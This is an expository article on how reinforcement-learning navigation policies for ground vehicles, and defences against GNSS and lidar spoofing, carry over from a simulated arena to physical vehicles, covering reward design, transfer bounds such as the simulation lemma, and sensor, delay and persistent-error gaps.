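# Do reinforcement-learning navigation policies for ground vehicles, and their defences against spoofing, carry over from simulation to physical vehicles?

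## The simulated arena and the two questions of transfer

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Roboticists use the method to teach wheeled robots and larger unmanned ground vehicles to reach a destination without hitting anything, and they usually train them in a simulator. A simulator also lets them stage attacks cheaply. They can falsify the position or distances that the vehicle's sensors report, count the crashes, then add a defence and count again. Such an experiment measures both how well the vehicle drives and how much the defence helps, and either result may carry over to a physical vehicle without the other.

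### Learning to drive to a goal

Several times a second, the vehicle receives an *observation*, the data it acts on. The *policy*, a learned function that is now almost always a neural network, turns the observation into an *action*, here a speed and a steering command. The simulator carries out the action and returns a *reward*, a number that is high for progress and low for a crash. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

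Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, describe a typical set-up. Their observation contains the readings of a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser beams), the distance and angle to the goal, and the robot's current speed and turning rate. The action is a forward speed of up to 0.5 metres per second and a turning rate of up to 90 degrees per second either way. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something or uses up its 200 steps. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards,

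$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes a reward worth less the later it comes.

Software must infer the vehicle's position from sensor readings, and it has no readings from behind the next obstacle. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of transfer from simulators to hardware, therefore treats robot control as a *partially observed* decision problem. In this framing, a sensor model turns the true state of the world into an observation, and the policy has to act on what the observations so far imply about that state. On a physical vehicle, a state estimator, often a Kalman filter, does much of this inference by combining satellite positioning (GNSS, of which GPS is one system) with data from wheel and motion sensors.

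Simulation studies often skip this step. Yin, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Random Network Distillation Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for AGV Path Planning*, include the exact coordinates of the vehicle and target in the observation. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) assumes that some localisation method supplies the goal's relative position. That is reasonable in a study of obstacle avoidance, but it leaves out the localisation that a position spoofer attacks. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, asked researchers to state when a method relies on perfect GPS or perfect odometry (position reckoned from the vehicle's own motion).

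### The arena

The running example is a composite, not the set-up of any one publication. Its defining features are its size, fixed obstacles, single start and goal, and the kinds of data and commands it uses. Every other value in the table is an assumption, chosen to be plausible and to make the arithmetic concrete.

| Element | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Flat square, 100 by 100 m, with walls | Size given, rest assumed |
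| Obstacles | 100 posts and boxes, in the same places in every episode | Fixed obstacles given, number and layout assumed |
| Start and goal | (10, 10) and (90, 90), 113 m apart in a straight line | Assumed |
| Arrival | Within 1 m of the goal | Assumed |
| Lidar | 180 beams, 15 m range | Assumed |
| Position | GNSS-based estimate with a random error of about 0.5 m | Assumed |
| Commands | Speed 0 to 2 m/s, turning rate up to 1 radian per second either way | Assumed |
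| Timing | 5 decisions per second, limit of 200 seconds | Assumed |

This arena is large by the standards of the literature. *Goal-Driven Autonomous Exploration Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used one of 10 by 10 metres. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Self-Improvement*, Olayemi, Van and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for a Husky, a four-wheeled research vehicle, in a walled area of 20 by 15 metres. The units of a "100 by 100" map can also be grid cells, as in *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration in Partially Observable Environments* (2020). Anderson and colleagues recommended that one unit in a simulator always equal one metre, which would remove the ambiguity.

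The lidar has a range of 15 metres and covers at most 7 per cent of the ground at once, so the vehicle depends on its position estimate for everything farther away. Because the boxes never move, training can also produce a policy that steers around them partly by reported position rather than by lidar alone. A policy can depend heavily on its training layout. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the success rate with the standard training method fell from 93 per cent in the training environment to 74 per cent in an unseen one.

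A plausible reward for the arena follows their formula:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +10 & \text{if the vehicle reaches the goal} \\ -10 & \text{if it hits an obstacle} \\ 0.1\,(d_t - d_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the goal in metres at step $t$; the two tens are Wang and colleagues' values and the factor 0.1 is assumed. Training would be very slow without the progress term in the third line. At full speed the straight route takes 57 seconds, or 283 decisions. With γ = 0.99 the +10 for arrival is worth only about 0.6 at the start, and an untrained policy almost never arrives by chance. The progress term gives 0.04 for every step taken at full speed towards the goal, so the algorithm gets feedback from the first second. The simulator computes $d_t$ from the true position. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards and stopping rules often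 use information of this kind, which no physical robot has.

Three rates describe the outcome over a set of test episodes. The *success rate* is the share in which the vehicle arrives, the *collision rate* is the share that ends in a crash, and the *timeout rate* is the remainder. If every episode ends in exactly one of these ways, the rates add up to 100 per cent, so their sum can be used to check reported figures. Olayemi and colleagues report 85, 10 and 5 per cent for their own method in simulation. For two comparison methods, the collision rates in their text are swapped relative to those in their table, and only the table's figures add up to 100 per cent.

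For path efficiency, Anderson and colleagues proposed *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{successes}} \min\left(1,\ \frac{L_k}{D_k}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of test episodes, including failures, but only successful episodes add to the sum. $L_k$ is the length of the shortest possible path in episode $k$, and $D_k$ is the length of the path driven. A vehicle that always arrives but drives twice the necessary distance scores 0.5. A vehicle that takes the shortest path in half the episodes and fails in the rest gets the same score, so SPL should never be the only metric in a safety test. SPL also ignores time, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that a vehicle can pause or pivot on the spot without lowering its score.

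A vehicle under attack may stop in the wrong place and report success because its position estimate is false, so the evaluation must use its true position. The result also depends on the arrival radius. *Goal-Driven Autonomous Exploration* counts a goal as reached within 1 metre, while *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) allows 2 metres. An attack that shifts the vehicle's position by 1.5 metres at the goal would therefore count as successful under the first rule but not the second.

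### Why researchers use such arenas, and what this one omits

One reason to train in simulation is speed. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 512 copies of the robot trained in parallel, and each training run took about 25 million steps. At five decisions per second, a single physical vehicle would have to drive non-stop for 57 days to gain the same experience. Safety is an equally strong reason, because a policy learns to avoid collisions by having them. *Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning for Off-Road Navigation of an UGV* adds that vehicles can overturn during off-road training. A simulator can also repeat an episode exactly, with and without an attack, which no outdoor test can do. Anderson and colleagues quoted an old robotics jibe that "simulations are doomed to succeed", but favoured simulation for its repeatability.

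This arena omits a great deal:

- **Moving people and vehicles.** Zhu, Wan Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning of Mobile Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environment*, warn that policies trained only in static scenes struggle once things move. For a fixed and known layout they would not choose reinforcement learning at all, since classical route planners are fast and optimal there.
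- **Slopes and weather.** The ground is level and dry, and no rain or dust scatters the laser beams.
- **Wheel slip.** The simulated vehicle goes exactly where its wheels take it. *JPPD* (2026) moved a planner from a flat simulator into one with three-dimensional physics, slip and varying friction, and reported only a small loss. That test used a 12-metre indoor floor, so it says little about mud or gravel.
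- **Long missions.** A run lasts about a minute. A position error that grows by 5 centimetres per second stays under 3 metres on the way to the goal; in an hour it would reach 180 metres.
- **Real radio signals.** "GNSS" in the arena is the true position plus a random number. There is no antenna or receiver, and there are no buildings to reflect the signal.

Together these omissions make up much of the *domain gap*, the differences between simulator and physical world that change how a policy performs. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the reality gap and separate it from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's expected scores in simulation and on the physical robot. A large domain gap does not always produce a large performance gap, because a policy trained in a crude simulator can still drive well outdoors if it tolerates the differences.

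### Noise and attack

*Sensor noise* is unintended measurement error. Some of it varies independently from one time step to the next, and some persists. For example, a building can reflect satellite signals and shift the reported position to one side while the vehicle drives past. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that physical noise is often correlated over time and dependent on the surroundings, whereas many simulators add independent random noise with a fixed spread.

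Suppose the learned route takes a 1-metre-wide vehicle through a 4-metre gap between two boxes, and a reflection shifts its reported position by 2 metres. If the shift is along the direction of travel, the vehicle still passes through the gap safely. If it is sideways, a policy that uses the reported position to line up with the gap steers towards a box, and only the lidar can prevent a collision. Which of these happens is a matter of chance, because the reflection does not depend on where an error would do most harm.

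An attacker with the same 2 metres can choose the direction and timing of the error, shifting the position sideways towards a box, starting as the vehicle approaches the gap. Average performance under random errors is therefore a poor guide to performance under attack, even when the errors are the same size.

Research on learned policies studies this choice as an *adversarial perturbation*, a change to the observation that makes the policy fail while staying within a stated limit. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares attacks with a baseline that draws each error at random between −ε and +ε. One of the attacks searches for the perturbation that moves the policy's action as far as possible from what it would otherwise have been.

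Deliberate changes to sensor readings can affect a policy far more than random errors of the same size, because the attacker can make their effects add up. Consider a steering rule that adds the arena's 180 lidar readings with equal weight. If each reading errs at random by up to 10 centimetres, most of the errors cancel and the sum is typically off by about 0.8 metres. An attacker who raises every reading by 10 centimetres moves the sum by 18 metres, about 23 times as much. For small changes, a neural network usually behaves much like such a sum with unequal weights, and the attacker raises or lowers each reading according to its weight. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), simulated navigation policies that ordinarily had a low collision rate crashed far more often near inputs of this kind.

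*Spoofing*, the physical counterpart of editing the numbers in an observation, means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. The attacker has to get this signal past the receiver and the state estimator, and many perturbations that are easy to compute may be impossible to produce physically. A *drift attack* tries to get past the estimator by moving the reported position slowly enough to resemble ordinary error.

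### Two questions

The first question is whether ordinary navigation transfers, meaning that the policy reaches its goal about as often on the physical vehicle as in the arena. The second is whether the measured benefit of a defence transfers. That benefit is the success rate under attack with the defence minus the success rate under the same attack without it.

The two questions can have different answers, as a constructed example shows. The vehicle estimates its position by counting wheel turns, and the defence compares this estimate with the GNSS position. When the two differ by more than 1 metre, the vehicle ignores GNSS and navigates by the wheel-based estimate. In the simulated arena the wheels never slip, so the estimate is nearly exact and the defence catches almost any false shift in the GNSS position large enough to make the vehicle miss its goal.

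On wet grass the wheels slip by 5 per cent. Over 113 metres the reckoning runs nearly 6 metres ahead of the truth, and the alarm goes off on honest runs. The engineers raise the threshold to 7 metres, and with GNSS and lidar in charge again the vehicle drives well. An attacker now shifts the reported position 5 metres forward along the route. The false position agrees with the slipping wheels better than the true one did, so there is no alarm, and the vehicle stops 5 metres short. Success rates for such a case (invented for illustration) might look like this:

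| Condition | Arena | Physical vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 95% | 91% |
| No attack, defence on | 95% | 90% |
| Attack, no defence | 10% | 12% |
| Attack, defence on | 90% | 14% |

Navigation has transferred with a loss of 4 or 5 points, but the benefit of the defence has shrunk from 80 points to 2. A trial without an attacker would have covered only the first two rows and would not have revealed the problem with the defence.

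An attack's effectiveness can also differ between simulator and vehicle. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) tested spoofing attacks on the lidar that a ground vehicle used to locate itself, both in simulation and physically. Injecting false points worked better in simulation, but removing real points worked better on the physical vehicle, partly because the spoofing equipment could fill only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 scanning layers. A designer who ranked the threats by the simulated results would have defended first against the attack that was weaker on the vehicle.

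## What theory guarantees about transfer

Testing whether a policy transfers takes a physical vehicle, and testing whether a defence transfers also takes a physical attack. It would be cheaper to measure how far the simulator departs from the physical world and use a theorem to calculate how far a policy's score could fall. Such theorems exist, including for vehicles under attack, but for an arena like the one above, their guarantees are usually too weak to be useful as numbers. The theorems are more useful for showing which conditions transfer depends on.

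### One policy in two worlds

The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). It compares the same policy in two worlds with the same states and actions, here the physical world and the simulator (marked with a hat).

- $s$ is a state: everything about the vehicle and its surroundings that affects what happens next.
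- $R(s)$ is the expected reward for one step from $s$ under the policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- $P(s'|s)$ is the probability that the policy's action leads from $s$ to $s'$.
- $V(s)$ is the *value* of $s$, the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. With discount factor γ it lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.
- $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference between $R$ and $\hat R$ in any state.
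- $\epsilon_T$ is the largest L1 distance between $P$ and $\hat P$ in any state, meaning the sum of $|P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)|$ over all $s'$. It is 0 if the worlds behave identically and 2 if their outcomes never overlap.

In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the lemma is

$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

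The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Subtracting this equation for the simulator from the one for the physical world gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = [R(s) - \hat R(s)] + \gamma \sum_{s'} [P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)]\,V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,[V(s') - \hat V(s')]$$

The first term is at most $\epsilon_R$. In the second, both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every $V(s')$ doesn't change the term. Subtracting half the maximum value leaves numbers with magnitude at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, so the term is at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. The third is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest value difference in any state. Therefore $\Delta \le \epsilon_R + \gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.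 Transition error is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice because one wrong transition can eliminate all later reward and a wrong transition can happen at every step.

Suppose γ = 0.99, the rewards match exactly and $\epsilon_T$ = 0.01. This simulator would be excellent, misplacing at most half a per cent of the probability at each step. Values run from 0 to 100, and the bound on the difference in value between simulation and vehicle is 49.5, so a policy worth 80 in simulation could be worth as little as 30.5 on the vehicle. A reward error of 0.01 would add only 1 point to the bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast between reward and transition errors. The transition error would have to be about 0.001 to bring the bound down to 5 points.

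Part of this weakness comes from the proof. As Lobel and Parr point out, it lets a further half per cent of the probability go astray at every step, until the total exceeds 100 per cent. Their own bound avoids this double counting:

$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

In the worked case the bound is 33.1. They show with a two-state example that no better bound is possible from $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ alone. The example can be pictured as a vehicle that, in one world, earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other world, it has a 0.5 per cent chance per step of getting permanently stuck and earning nothing from then on. The two values are 100 and 66.9, a difference of 33.1.

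The same reasoning bounds success rates. After $t$ steps, the probability distributions of the vehicle's state in the simulator and in the physical arena overlap by at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. This lower bound falls to 24 per cent over the 283 steps of the arena's direct route. If a policy always arrives within 283 steps in the simulator, the theorem guarantees only that it will arrive in at least 24 per cent of physical runs.

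When both worlds are deterministic, the L1 distance also counts an error of 2 centimetres as heavily as one of 2 kilometres. At full speed the arena's vehicle advances 40 centimetres per step, and with 5 per cent wheel slip it would advance 38. These outcomes do not overlap, so $\epsilon_T$ is 2 and even the improved bound is 99 out of 100. Lobel and Parr mention related work that bounds the error for worlds in which nearby states lead to nearby states. Such a bound suits a rolling vehicle better, but collisions violate its condition, since a few centimetres can determine whether the vehicle clips a post.

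### An attacker who changes the observation

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an attacker to this model and calls the result a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. The vehicle is in state $s$, but the policy receives ν(s), where ν is the attacker's rule for falsifying observations. The false observation must come from an allowed set B(s), for example all observations that put the vehicle within 2 metres of its true position. The policy chooses its action from the false observation, but the vehicle's next state depends on that action and the true state.

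Their bound on the value that the worst attacker can destroy is

$$\max_s\,[V_{\pi}(s) - V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)] \;\le\; \alpha\,\max_s\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

Here π∘ν is the policy π acting on observations falsified by ν, ν* is the most harmful ν allowed, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the L1 distance between two sets of action probabilities, so it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If no observation in B(s) changes the policy's action probabilities much, even a perfect attacker can do little damage.

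With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is about 19,800. A distance of 0.01 then gives a bound of 198, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 100. If a policy issues one definite command in each state, any change in that command raises the distance to 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the commands, which makes the distance roughly proportional to the change in command when that change is small.

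The formula has been more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with a penalty for changing their actions within B(s). On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, an ordinary policy's average reward fell from 3,168 to 2,915 under random errors and to about 730 under the strongest attack. A policy trained with the penalty averaged 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under the strongest one.

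### When a result under attack carries over

Zhang and colleagues' bound compares an attacked policy with an unattacked one in the same world. A guarantee about transfer also requires comparing an attack in the arena with an attack on the vehicle, and the simulation lemma provides that comparison.

If the attacker follows a fixed rule ν, the policy and the attacker together map true states to actions, so they form another policy. The simulation lemma holds for every policy, so it applies to this one. If $b$ is the lemma's bound, the policy's value under this attack on the physical vehicle is within $b$ of its value under the same attack in the arena.

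Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker reacts only to the current state, but a drift attacker keeps track of how far the reported position has already moved. To fit this assumption, the state $s$ must include that offset, as well as the memory of the state estimator and of any defence. If the physical receiver responds to the false signal differently from the simulated one, the difference counts towards $\epsilon_T$.

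A defence's benefit is the difference between two such values, so it is uncertain by up to $2b$. In the worked case that is 66 points out of 100, even with Lobel and Parr's improved bound.

The argument extends to the worst attacker on one condition. Let $W$ be the policy's value under the most harmful rule available to the physical attacker, ν°, and let $\hat W$ be its value under the most harmful rule available in the simulator. If the simulated attacker could also have used ν°, then

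$$\hat W \;\le\; \hat V_{\pi\circ\nu^\circ} \;\le\; V_{\pi\circ\nu^\circ} + b \;=\; W + b$$

The first inequality holds because the worst simulated result is at least as bad as the result of any simulated option. The second follows from the simulation lemma. The policy's worst physical value is therefore at least $\hat W - b$. This bound still holds if the simulated attacker has extra options, since they can only lower $\hat W$.

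If the physical attacker has an option that the simulated attacker lacks, the first inequality can fail, and making the simulator more accurate does not help. Suppose a policy steers the 1-metre-wide vehicle from the earlier example through the 4-metre gap by reported position alone, with 1.5 metres to spare on each side. The simulated attacker can shift that position by up to 1 metre, so the vehicle never crashes. If the physical attacker can shift it by 2 metres, the vehicle can crash on every run, even if the simulator's physics is perfect and $b$ is therefore zero. The same problem arises if the physical attacker can falsify lidar and position together while the simulated one can falsify only position.

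Whether a worst-case result transfers therefore depends as much on the *threat model* (what an attacker can know, change and reach) as on the physics.

### Training for the average world or the worst one

Instead of making one simulator more accurate, engineers can train the policy in many. Domain randomisation varies settings such as friction and sensor error from episode to episode. If ξ stands for one choice of settings, $p$ for the distribution from which the simulator draws them, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ for the policy's expected discounted reward under those settings, training looks for the best average:

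$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\,[J_\xi(\pi)]$$

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for the best worst case. A second learned policy μ, the adversary, disturbs the vehicle and earns whatever the vehicle loses:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu}\ J_{\mu}(\pi)$$

Maximising average success and maximising worst-case success can favour different policies. Suppose one policy succeeds in 98 per cent of runs on nine surfaces and 20 per cent on a tenth, while another succeeds in 85 per cent on all ten. The first has the higher average, at 90.2 per cent, but its worst case is 20 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the second.

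Worst-case training also depends on what the adversary can change. In Pinto and colleagues' method, it applies physical forces. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025), it alters the policy's commands within a fixed limit. The paper names the gap between simulator and reality as one source of such errors. For example, a 5 per cent wheel slip resembles an adversary that reduces the arena vehicle's speed by up to 0.1 metres per second. Neither adversary falsifies observations, so neither training objective includes spoofing. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that the adversary can also learn faster than the policy and produce disturbances so strong that training becomes unstable.

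For the average-case objective, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that a policy can transfer without any physical training data. They measure the *sim-to-real gap*, the value of the best possible policy in the physical world minus the value of the trained policy there. With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of $H$ steps, the gap can be at most $H$. For a set of $M$ simulators, they show that it grows no faster than

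$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

up to a constant factor. $D$ limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Because the gap grows roughly with the square root of $H$, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

The proof imagines a policy that works out which simulator it is in and then acts accordingly. If this policy loses at most $C$ in every simulator, the policy with the best average can lose at most $MC$ in any one of them, since a larger loss in one would pull its average below that of the imagined policy. The result rests on four assumptions:

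- **The physical world is one of the simulated ones.** *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) makes the same assumption.
- **Training finds the policy with the best average.** In practice, training only approximates it.
- **The policy has memory.** It needs its past observations to work out which world it is in.
- **Every state is reachable from every other.** Without this assumption, Chen and colleagues show, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, like the worst possible gap.

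The last assumption fails in the arena, where a crash ends the episode. A vehicle can learn how slippery the ground is by skidding, but only if the skid doesn't cause a crash. The bound is also uninformative for short runs. With ten simulators and the arena's limit of 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 3,000 even if $D$ and the constant factor are both 1, while the gap cannot exceed 1,000.

When settings such as friction vary continuously, Chen and colleagues also assume that training has a positive probability of sampling worlds close to the physical one. The main term of their bound is divided by that probability, so if only 1 per cent of the training worlds resemble a vehicle under attack, the term is 100 times as large as it would be if all of them did.

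### How often the attacker interferes

None of these bounds depends on how often the attacker succeeds in falsifying an observation. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, include that frequency in a study of small drones that keep apart by sharing their GPS positions. At each step, with probability $R$, an adversarial observation within fixed limits replaces the true one. They bound the expected loss of value by

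$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

$Q_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value that any action can have. $B$ is an upper limit on how much the false observation changes the policy's action probabilities on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero if nothing changes). The bound on the loss is proportional to $R$, so halving the frequency of false observations halves the bound.

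On the arena's scale, with γ = 0.99, $Q_{\max}$ = 100 and an assumed $B$ of 0.01, the bound is 14 points if 1 per cent of observations are false. If 35 per cent are false, the bound is 490 points, which exceeds the maximum of 100. In simulation, the robust policy still had almost no near-collisions at that rate.

The limit $B$ also has to hold for the attack that occurs. Zongo and colleagues' attacker picks the false observation that appears worst to the policy, but Zhang and colleagues had warned that this can be the wrong target. A false position next to a wall appears bad but may only make the vehicle brake, which is harmless, whereas a false position in open ground appears good but can lead the vehicle into a real wall. A small $B$ for the first false position doesn't guarantee a small $B$ for the second. The proof also adds up losses over many steps, so $B$ has to hold on average in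 the states that the vehicle reaches under attack, including states that are rare in ordinary driving.

Finally, the model assumes that each observation is falsified independently of the last. At $R$ = 0.35, a sequence of ten observations, or two seconds of driving in the arena, would be entirely false about once in 36,000 times. In a drift attack, every observation is false once the drift has begun, and each error builds on the one before. Zongo and colleagues state that their model does not cover such an attacker, and they expect their method's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

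## How simulators and vehicles differ, and how training compensates

The simulation lemma summarises every difference between the simulated arena and the physical world in two numbers. To reduce those numbers, engineers need to know where the differences arise, because a slipping tyre and a late lidar scan need different remedies. Most of the differences arise within one control cycle, between the lidar's laser pulse and the tyres' contact with the ground.

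### From the sensor to the ground

A simulated lidar beam returns the distance to the first surface in its path, perhaps with a little noise, but a physical beam may return nothing. *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a drone with idealised lidar and found that the physical sensor returned many invalid distances of zero, even when it faced a plain wall. The drone also hit some thin obstacles. Software that treats these zeros as real distances places an obstacle right against the vehicle, but discarding them can make it miss a thin post.

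Glass is harder to handle because the false reading looks normal. The lidar may measure the distance to the pane, to an object behind it or to a reflected object (Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger, 2024, *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization*). *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined camera and lidar data to restore missing panes to maps, recovering 85 per cent of the glass in nine building-scale scenes. A camera alone can also miss glass, as a four-legged Spot robot's camera did with an office's glass wall in two trials (*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, 2026). The software planned a path through the glass, the robot's own collision detection did not react, and an operator had to end each trial.

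Varying the simulated lidar during training helps only partly. *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion* (2026) reports results from three tests on difficult terrain. Policies trained without such variation had success rates of 95, 95 and 100 per cent in simulation, but only 50, 40 and 80 per cent on the physical robot. With the variation, the physical rates were 60, 55 and 100 per cent for one lidar model. The simulator had to match the sensor's number of beams and field of view, and also the directions in which it samples in each frame.

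The state estimator then uses the sensor readings to estimate the vehicle's position, and the next subsection covers the errors in that estimate. This processing takes time, as do the policy's calculations and communication with the motors. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators leave out this delay because they pause the physics until the policy returns an action. A physical vehicle keeps moving during the delay, so the command it receives is based on an old observation.

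With a total delay $t_d$, speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

For a delay of 200 milliseconds and braking at 2 m/s², this gives:

| Speed | Travelled before any response | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 1 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 2 m | 25 m | 27 m |

At the arena's top speed of 2 m/s, the vehicle travels 40 centimetres during the delay, which matters little with a lidar range of 15 metres. At 10 m/s it cannot stop for an obstacle that it first detects at 15 metres. The highest speed at which it can stop within that range is about 7.4 m/s.

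Even a slow vehicle is sensitive to delay when it turns. At 1 radian per second, it turns 11 degrees in 200 milliseconds, so a post 5 metres ahead ends up about 1 metre to the side of its observed position relative to the vehicle. Delays also vary from one cycle to the next. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) cites a remedy by Sandha and colleagues, who trained policies under varying delays and included the timing in the observation. Their policy transferred to a DeepRacer, a small model car.

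The policy's command then goes to a low-level controller, which drives the motors to produce the requested speed. The arena's vehicle reaches that speed at once, but physical motors need time. *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026), a navigation system for drones and legged robots, allows for rise times of 0.32 to 1.12 seconds when the commanded speed changes. The longest rise time is about eleven times the largest observation delay it allows for.

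A simulated motor can also be too slow. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) limited a simulated servo to 2 radians per second, while the physical one reached 10. Motor torque also falls with battery voltage. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators rarely model this, so a policy may command an acceleration that a partly drained vehicle cannot deliver.

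Finally, braking depends on tyre grip. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of a 4-Wheel Independent Steering Mobile Robot* (Lee and Joe, 2026) uses friction coefficients from 0.3 for wet grass to 1.0 for dry asphalt. On level ground, a coefficient of 0.3 allows braking at up to 2.9 m/s², enough for the calculation above. Down a 10-degree slope, it allows only 1.2 m/s², and the braking distance from 2 m/s grows from 1 metre to 1.7. Small errors in a simulator's friction and slope can therefore combine to produce a large error in braking.

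### Position errors that persist

The arena adds a new, independent error to the position at every step, whereas errors in satellite positioning change much more slowly. Models of the errors in measured satellite distances often use a time constant of about 100 seconds (Dunik and Orejas, 2024, *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*). The error in a position calculated from those distances alone has the same time constant.

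The usual model is a *first-order Gauss–Markov process*. In the discrete form that *Towards Hybrid Lunar PNT* (2025) uses for satellite orbit and clock errors, each error is a slightly reduced copy of the last one plus a small new random part:

$$e_{k+1} = e^{-T/\tau}\,e_k + w_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w_k) = \sigma^2\left(1 - e^{-2T/\tau}\right)$$

Here $e_k$ is the error in reading $k$, $T$ is the time between readings, τ is the time constant and σ is the long-run standard deviation of the error. The variance of the new part $w_k$ is chosen to keep the standard deviation of the error at σ. If τ is very short, the formula gives independent noise.

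Suppose the sideways error has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, as with a cheaper receiver than the arena's, and that readings arrive five times a second. With τ = 100 seconds, each error keeps 99.8 per cent of the previous one. The two kinds of noise have the same size at any one moment but very different effects:

| | Independent errors | Persistent error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change between readings | 2.1 m | 0.09 m |
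| Typical error after averaging ten readings | 0.47 m | 1.495 m |
| Chance that the averaged error exceeds 1.5 m | 0.16% | 32% |

Averaging ten readings divides the spread of their error by √10 if the errors are independent. A persistent error is nearly the same in all ten readings, so averaging removes almost none of it. To reduce the spread to 0.47 metres, the vehicle would have to stand still and average readings for about half an hour.

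Training on independent noise therefore rewards a policy for relying on position errors to cancel out, which fails when the errors persist. A policy with memory can learn to average its recent positions. Even without memory, the vehicle's slow response smooths the steering, because an error to the left is soon followed by one to the right. The 1-metre-wide vehicle in the 4-metre gap has 1.5 metres to spare on each side. If it steers only by its averaged position, it hits a box in about one run in 640 with independent noise, but in almost one run in three with persistent noise of the same size.

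The consequences for a spoofing defence are just as serious. A detector might compare the averaged GNSS position with an accurate independent estimate and raise an alarm when the two differ by at least 1.5 metres. It would almost never raise a false alarm in the arena, but on the vehicle, errors would exceed the threshold about a third of the time even without spoofing. Raising the threshold would help an attacker, as in the wet-grass example. The persistence of errors also changes the timing of alarms. In an example by Dunik and Orejas, a false-alarm probability of one in a million per reading falls to about 0.16 in a million after 100 readings without an alarm, because the next reading will probably resemble the last.

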